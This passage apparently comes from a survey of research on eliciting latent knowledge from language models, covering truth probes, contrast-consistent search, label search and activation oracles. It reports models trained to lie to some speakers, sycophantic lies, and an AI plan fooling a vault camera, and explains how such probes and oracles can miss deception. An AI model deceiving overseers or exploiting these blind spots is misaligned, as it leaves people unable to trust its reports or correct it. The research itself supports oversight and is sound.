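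*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes a case where the rule would probably fail. Probes trained on simple affirmative statements separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probes labeled true negated statements false and false ones true. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. A developer who had only affirmative statements would see excellent scores at layer 4 and have no reason to look further.

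#### Flagging Bob without labels

Mallen and colleagues also tried anomaly detection. For each of Alice's easy questions, they collected the probe scores from all layers into one list and calculated how these lists usually vary. For a new question with the list *x*, the detector computes the Mahalanobis distance:

√((*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ))

Here μ is the average list and Σ describes how the scores vary together, so a large distance means the layers' scores form an unusual combination. With the best probing methods, this distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95, even though the detector had no examples of Bob beforehand. Results were clearly weaker on three question sets, including the one about capitals, probably because the models had not learned Bob's mistakes well.

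AUROC does not determine the distance above which a developer should distrust the model. A developer who has only easy questions must still choose that threshold, and hard questions may look unusual even when the model answers them correctly.

#### What makes quirky models an easy case

Each model had learned the correct answers during fine-tuning, so the probe was looking for something the researchers had just trained the model to compute. People also have words for the facts involved, such as sums and capitals, so there is no ontology mismatch to bridge. Results also depended on how a model had learned to make mistakes. The researchers mostly used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. When they retrained all the weights instead, the best method's recovery fell from 76 to 69 percent. A model that picked up human errors during its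 original training might represent them in yet another way.

### Searching for the truth without labels

A probe that learns from labels can learn the labelers' mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

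CCS turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It runs the model on both and subtracts the average activation for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and likewise for "No", so that the final word itself matters less. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimizes this loss, averaged over the questions:

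loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one. The second term prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The loss does not determine whether a high score means "true" or "false", so Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading was more accurate.

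"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten datasets of questions with known answers. CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, excluding one model that had trained on most of these datasets. Asking the models directly gave 67.2 percent, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7 percent. CCS used no labels and sometimes did well with a single pair of texts, which is about as little data as an elicitation method can use.

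In a test closer to ELK, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before each new question, hoping that the model would copy the errors. For one model, UnifiedQA, this lowered the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS stayed accurate, at 82.1 percent before and 83.8 percent after. The researchers noted, however, that correctly answered questions had a similar effect. The unfamiliar format may have confused the model, rather than leading it to say things it knew to be false.

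These tests used the datasets' own answers as the truth and did not simulate a labeler who was wrong. A direction would therefore have scored just as well if it tracked what a sensible person would say instead of the truth.

### How many features look like truth

Burns recognized this problem and argued that a little extra information could solve it. His argument has three parts:

1. A model will consistently represent only a few features that behave like truth. To predict text, it helps to represent whether a claim is true and whether people would believe it, but there is little use in working out what one particular celebrity would think of every claim.
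2. A search can list these features. After finding one that passes the consistency test, it looks for another that also passes and is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.
3. One feature on the list will be what the model itself takes to be true, so a few bits of information are enough to pick it out.

If the list has eight features, three yes-or-no answers identify the right one. On this view, ease of elicitation is only needed to produce the list, and the right feature is chosen from it by some other method.

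Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argued against the first part in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They first proved that a probe can reach the lowest possible CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of words. If the probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't, the two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero. They also proved that any probe, even an imperfect one, can be changed to classify the questions in any way without changing a slightly corrected version of the loss.

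These proofs show that some bad probes have the same loss as a good one. They don't show that these bad probes can be linear or that training would find them, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments.

#### Probes that found Alice's opinion

The simplest experiment in "Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of movie reviews and trained probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) and two other methods that don't use labels were meant to detect whether each review was positive, but they did no better than guessing. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word with 100 percent accuracy.

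A more realistic experiment added a character's opinion. Each text described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, gave a review, and then said that Alice thought it was positive or negative, chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion, not the tone of the review. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may instead have checked only whether the word after "Alice thinks" matched the word at the end of the text.

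Their third experiment rules out that shortcut because the text never stated Alice's opinion on the final example. It also comes closest to the human simulator. Alice classified texts by topic and answered correctly, except that she always gave a wrong answer about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, predicted her wrong answer for texts about companies and the correct answer for other topics. The two other methods stayed accurate.

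In this case the truth and the character's opinion were equally easy to elicit, since the same method with the same data found one or the other depending on its random initialization. A probe trained with labels found the truth in all of these experiments, so the models did represent it.

#### Choosing from the list

Farquhar and colleagues argued in reply to Burns that there are good reasons to expect a model trained on the internet to represent the beliefs of many groups, such as political parties, religions and people with particular superstitions. Each group's beliefs are roughly consistent, so they would pass a consistency test, and adding more consistency requirements would not rule them out.

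This reply is plausible, but Burns's claim concerns features that a model computes for every input, while the experiments placed a character in the text. The number of features may also matter less than either side suggests, since picking one of a thousand candidates takes ten bits of information, compared with three for one of eight. It is harder to get the bits that separate the model's own view from that of well-informed people. A question about companies is enough to rule out Alice, but here a developer needs a question on which those people are wrong, and someone who knows the answer.

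CCS also did poorly in later tests on the quirky models. When it trained on Alice's easy questions, it recovered 54 percent of the gap. When it trained on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones, it recovered only 15 percent, although the reason for using CCS is to handle such questions without labels. On one model, Mistral 7B, varying the wording of the questions reduced its recovery from 67 percent to about zero. But CCS rarely switched to Bob's answers, and its score on the training questions predicted its score on Bob's questions much better than it did for probes that used labels.

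### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, replaced the probe with a search for labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for a set of labels that make sense together according to the model, and then fine-tunes the model on them. It scores a set of labels as follows:

score = α · Σ log P(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, all the other labels) − number of contradictions

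Here *yᵢ* is the label for example *xᵢ*, P is the probability the model gives that label after reading all the other labeled examples, and α sets the balance between the two terms. For example, the data might contain the claims "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", along with the reverse of each. Labeling both claims true and both reverses false fits a single idea of harmlessness, so each label is easy to predict from the others. Labeling the first claim true and the second false is also logically consistent, but the labels no longer fit one idea, so they are harder to predict from one another.

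The search starts from eight random labels, then adds or changes one label at a time, mostly keeping the changes that raise the score. It needs no human labels, but has to run the model many times. Wen and colleagues compared the accuracy of the resulting models with that of models trained on existing labels and with CCS:

| Task | Existing labels | Labels found by the search | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
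| Checking solutions to math problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Judging answers where misconceptions are common | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | Not reported |

In the third row, the existing labels came from ordinary human annotators. In the others, they were the datasets' reference answers.

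The second row is the most relevant to human simulation. It uses TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that many people answer with a popular mistake, so popular belief stands in for the labeler's opinion. The search recovered the truth almost as well as correct labels did. But a simulator of a well-informed person would have scored as well, because the people who wrote the reference answers knew the truth and many texts correct popular mistakes. Wen and colleagues also could not check whether the models had seen the test questions during their original training, though they give reasons to think this did not explain the results.

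The last row is the strongest evidence that elicitation can go beyond human judgment. Five annotators read pairs of blog posts and tried to pick the one written by a man. The correct answers came from the bloggers' own statements about their gender. The annotators' accuracy was 60 percent, where guessing gives 50. The search produced a model that was right about 80 percent of the time. Giving the model the annotators' labels as examples did not bring out this ability.

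The method finds the concept that is most prominent in the model given the question, so it works only when that concept is the right one, as it happened to be on the tasks in the table. Wen and colleagues invented a task in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and asked only which poem was better. The search did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun.

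### When something else is easier to find

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when it isn't, using Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Their methods included CCS, which is related to the label search but takes less compute, and probes trained on easy labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

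The first experiment added a feature that a method could detect instead of the truth. For each math problem, the models had to pick the correct one of two solutions, and the text mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the verb tense usually lowered it by less than 2.

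The result was starker for political statements, each labeled for both factual correctness and political leaning. Even when the question was about factual correctness, the answers of almost every method matched the political labels better than the factual ones. The only exceptions were groups of probes built in a particular way.

Two other tests resemble conditions that a developer would face:

- In a set of computer commands, the training examples were 99 or 100 percent safe and the task was to recognize malicious ones. This is like a SmartVault with almost no thefts on record. No method that trained on these examples reached an AUROC above 0.75. The probe from number comparisons reached 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one.
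- In a mixture of math solutions and political opinions, the methods should have been confident about the math and unsure about the opinions, which have no correct answer. They were about as confident on both.

Canavan and colleagues also tried combining many probes, and combining easy labels with methods that use no labels. This helped in some cases and failed in others. They warn that such failures can go unnoticed because the methods are meant for questions without reference answers. A developer may not discover that a probe has been tracking political leaning until something goes badly wrong. They did not test the original label search or any method that fine-tunes the model.

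### Two probes that agree on every checkable question

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reproduced the central difficulty of ELK in a small game. A language model reads a secret bit, 0 or 1, in its instructions, and a speaker then asks for it. The model should tell the truth to an ally and give the opposite bit to a rival.

| Speaker | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
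| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

If a researcher trains a probe for the secret bit using only conversations with allies, the labels are identical to those for the expected answer, so the resulting probe could be detecting either one. In conversations with rivals, the two have opposite labels, so the probe's AUROC for detecting the truth and its AUROC for detecting the expected answer must add up to one.

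Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B, an open model, until it lied to rivals every time. At the model's last layer, the probe trained on ally conversations scored 0.006 at predicting the truth in rival conversations, so it tracked the expected answer almost perfectly. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the model still represented the secret bit while lying about it. At earlier layers, probes trained only on ally conversations also found the bit, which agrees with the results on quirky models.

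An experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, which followed instructions to lie, produced two reporters very like the pair that ARC described. Both were linear probes for the same layer, and neither made any mistakes on new conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, one scored 0.986 and the other 0.080. The probes had the same size and running time, and no test on allies could distinguish them. The only difference was that the researcher had fitted one with this version of the instructions and the other with a different version.

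The repair requires labels for the rival conversations, which are the cases a developer can't label in ELK. The probe trained on both kinds of conversation also had about twice as many examples, which may explain some of its advantage. And because the instructions state the bit, a probe might read a stored copy of it. Jayabahu tried versions in which the model had to infer the bit, but no model lied reliably in any of them.

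Evidence from broader sets of statements is mixed. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on one kind of truth in Llama-3.3-70B usually worked on others, but missed sycophantic lies, in which a model favors the user's opinion over the truth. This gap was smaller in models that had not yet been trained as assistants. A probe trained on every kind at once did well on all of them, but this again required labeled examples of the lies.

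*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) offers a more hopeful result. It compares falsehoods that people of a past era believed with falsehoods they did not believe, and finds that the direction separating the two is almost at right angles to the direction for truth. A model can therefore represent what a group believes separately from what is true. The paper also cautions that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement sounds.

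### Models that describe another model's activations

A probe answers one question, but researchers have also trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations, which makes them much more like the reporter that ARC imagined. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents the general form of this idea. An activation oracle's prompt contains activations in place of some of the words, along with a question in plain language, such as what the other model is trying to do.

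Two tests of the oracles bear on latent knowledge. In one, a model had learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it, and the oracle had to name the word. In the other, the oracle had to detect that fine-tuning had made a model misaligned. The oracles' training data included no activations from fine-tuned models, so they could not have memorized what such models are like.

#### What an oracle costs

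*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes one way to train an oracle, using an open 27-billion-parameter model with a LoRA add-on. Training takes 4,500 steps of 64 examples each, or 288,000 examples, about 70 times as many as the probes for quirky models used. In most of the examples, the oracle has to describe the user or predict the text around an activation, and in another fifth it has to predict the target model's response. None of these tasks rewards the oracle for finding information that the target model has but does not reveal.

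Under the cost-based definition of knowledge, a correct answer from an oracle is weak evidence that the model being studied knows the answer, because the oracle is itself a capable language model and can find many answers on its own.

#### Reading or working it out

If a model has just read "The capital of Australia is Sydney", an oracle could determine in two ways whether the model takes this to be true. It might read the model's judgment from the model's activations, or it might recover the sentence from those activations and judge it using its own knowledge. Both methods give the answer "No", but the second doesn't show what the model had worked out. In the SmartVault, an oracle using the second method would recover the footage, see a diamond and report that all is well, as a human simulator does.

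*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tests whether descriptions of a model's activations contain information that isn't in the original text. It gives a second language model only that text. If this model answers the questions as well as one that reads the activations, the questions can't show that any information came from the activations. For some of the tasks that researchers had used to evaluate such methods, the descriptions seemed to add nothing to the text. Another check uses different models for the two roles, so that the one giving the description lacks some of the other's knowledge. Its results were less clear, and the method needs more work. There is the same doubt about whether descriptions from natural language autoencoders add anything to the text.

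Naming a model's secret word doesn't prove that an oracle read it from the activations, even if the text never contains the word, because the oracle could have guessed it from hints. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, built a model with a secret word and tried to uncover it. Some of their methods used only the model's outputs, while others used its internal state, for instance by treating a middle layer as if it were the last and seeing which words it made most likely. Both approaches were effective, so questioning the model from outside can be enough to find the word.

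An oracle is harder to check when it has the same knowledge as its subject. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it describes, so it could probably work out from a text whatever the subject could. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model itself, citing evidence that models explain their own computations better than other models can. This may give better access to the model's state, but it leaves no difference in knowledge between the persona and the model for a test to use.

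#### Answers too vague to check

An oracle can also fail to mention information it could have read from an activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* distinguishes between what an activation represents and what an oracle can put into words, and describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. If such an oracle didn't mention tampering, an auditor could not conclude that the model had no representation of it.

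*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes an earlier evaluation of published oracles on safety tasks, in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. One remedy is to ask the oracle several times and keep only the answers that usually recur, which should remove guesses that vary between attempts. It would not remove false answers that the oracle gives consistently, and an oracle that simulates a person would probably give such answers.

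### Answers that somebody already knew

All of these tests needed an answer key. Mallen and colleagues took theirs from arithmetic, facts about cities and published datasets. Wen and colleagues used reference answers and what bloggers had written about themselves, Jayabahu used the bit in the instructions, and Cywiński and colleagues used the word they had built the model around. The weak-to-strong experiments and the benchmarks for measurement tampering have the same limitation. Mallen and colleagues explain that in a field where human experts struggle, they would have no ground truth to measure progress against.

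The experiments can expose a reporter that imitates a particular person who is wrong, such as Bob, the Alice who dislikes capitalism, or a hurried annotator, but not one that imitates the best-informed people, because every question in the test has an answer that someone knows.

The blog experiment comes closest to testing a fact that people cannot check. Readers could not reliably tell who had written a post, but a model could do much better, and elicitation without labels drew out that ability. Still, the writer knew the answer, and the researchers could look up what the writer had said. When an AI system's plan fools the camera in a way that nobody understands, there may be no one to supply the answer.

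Current models may also lack one of the two features the tests are meant to separate. Burns guessed in 2022 that the truth-like features of language models at the time roughly represented what a human would call true, and that a separate feature for the model's own view might develop only in superhuman models. If so, a probe that finds the human view would pass tests on ordinary facts today, and researchers could not learn which feature the method finds when both are present until they tested it on a model with both.
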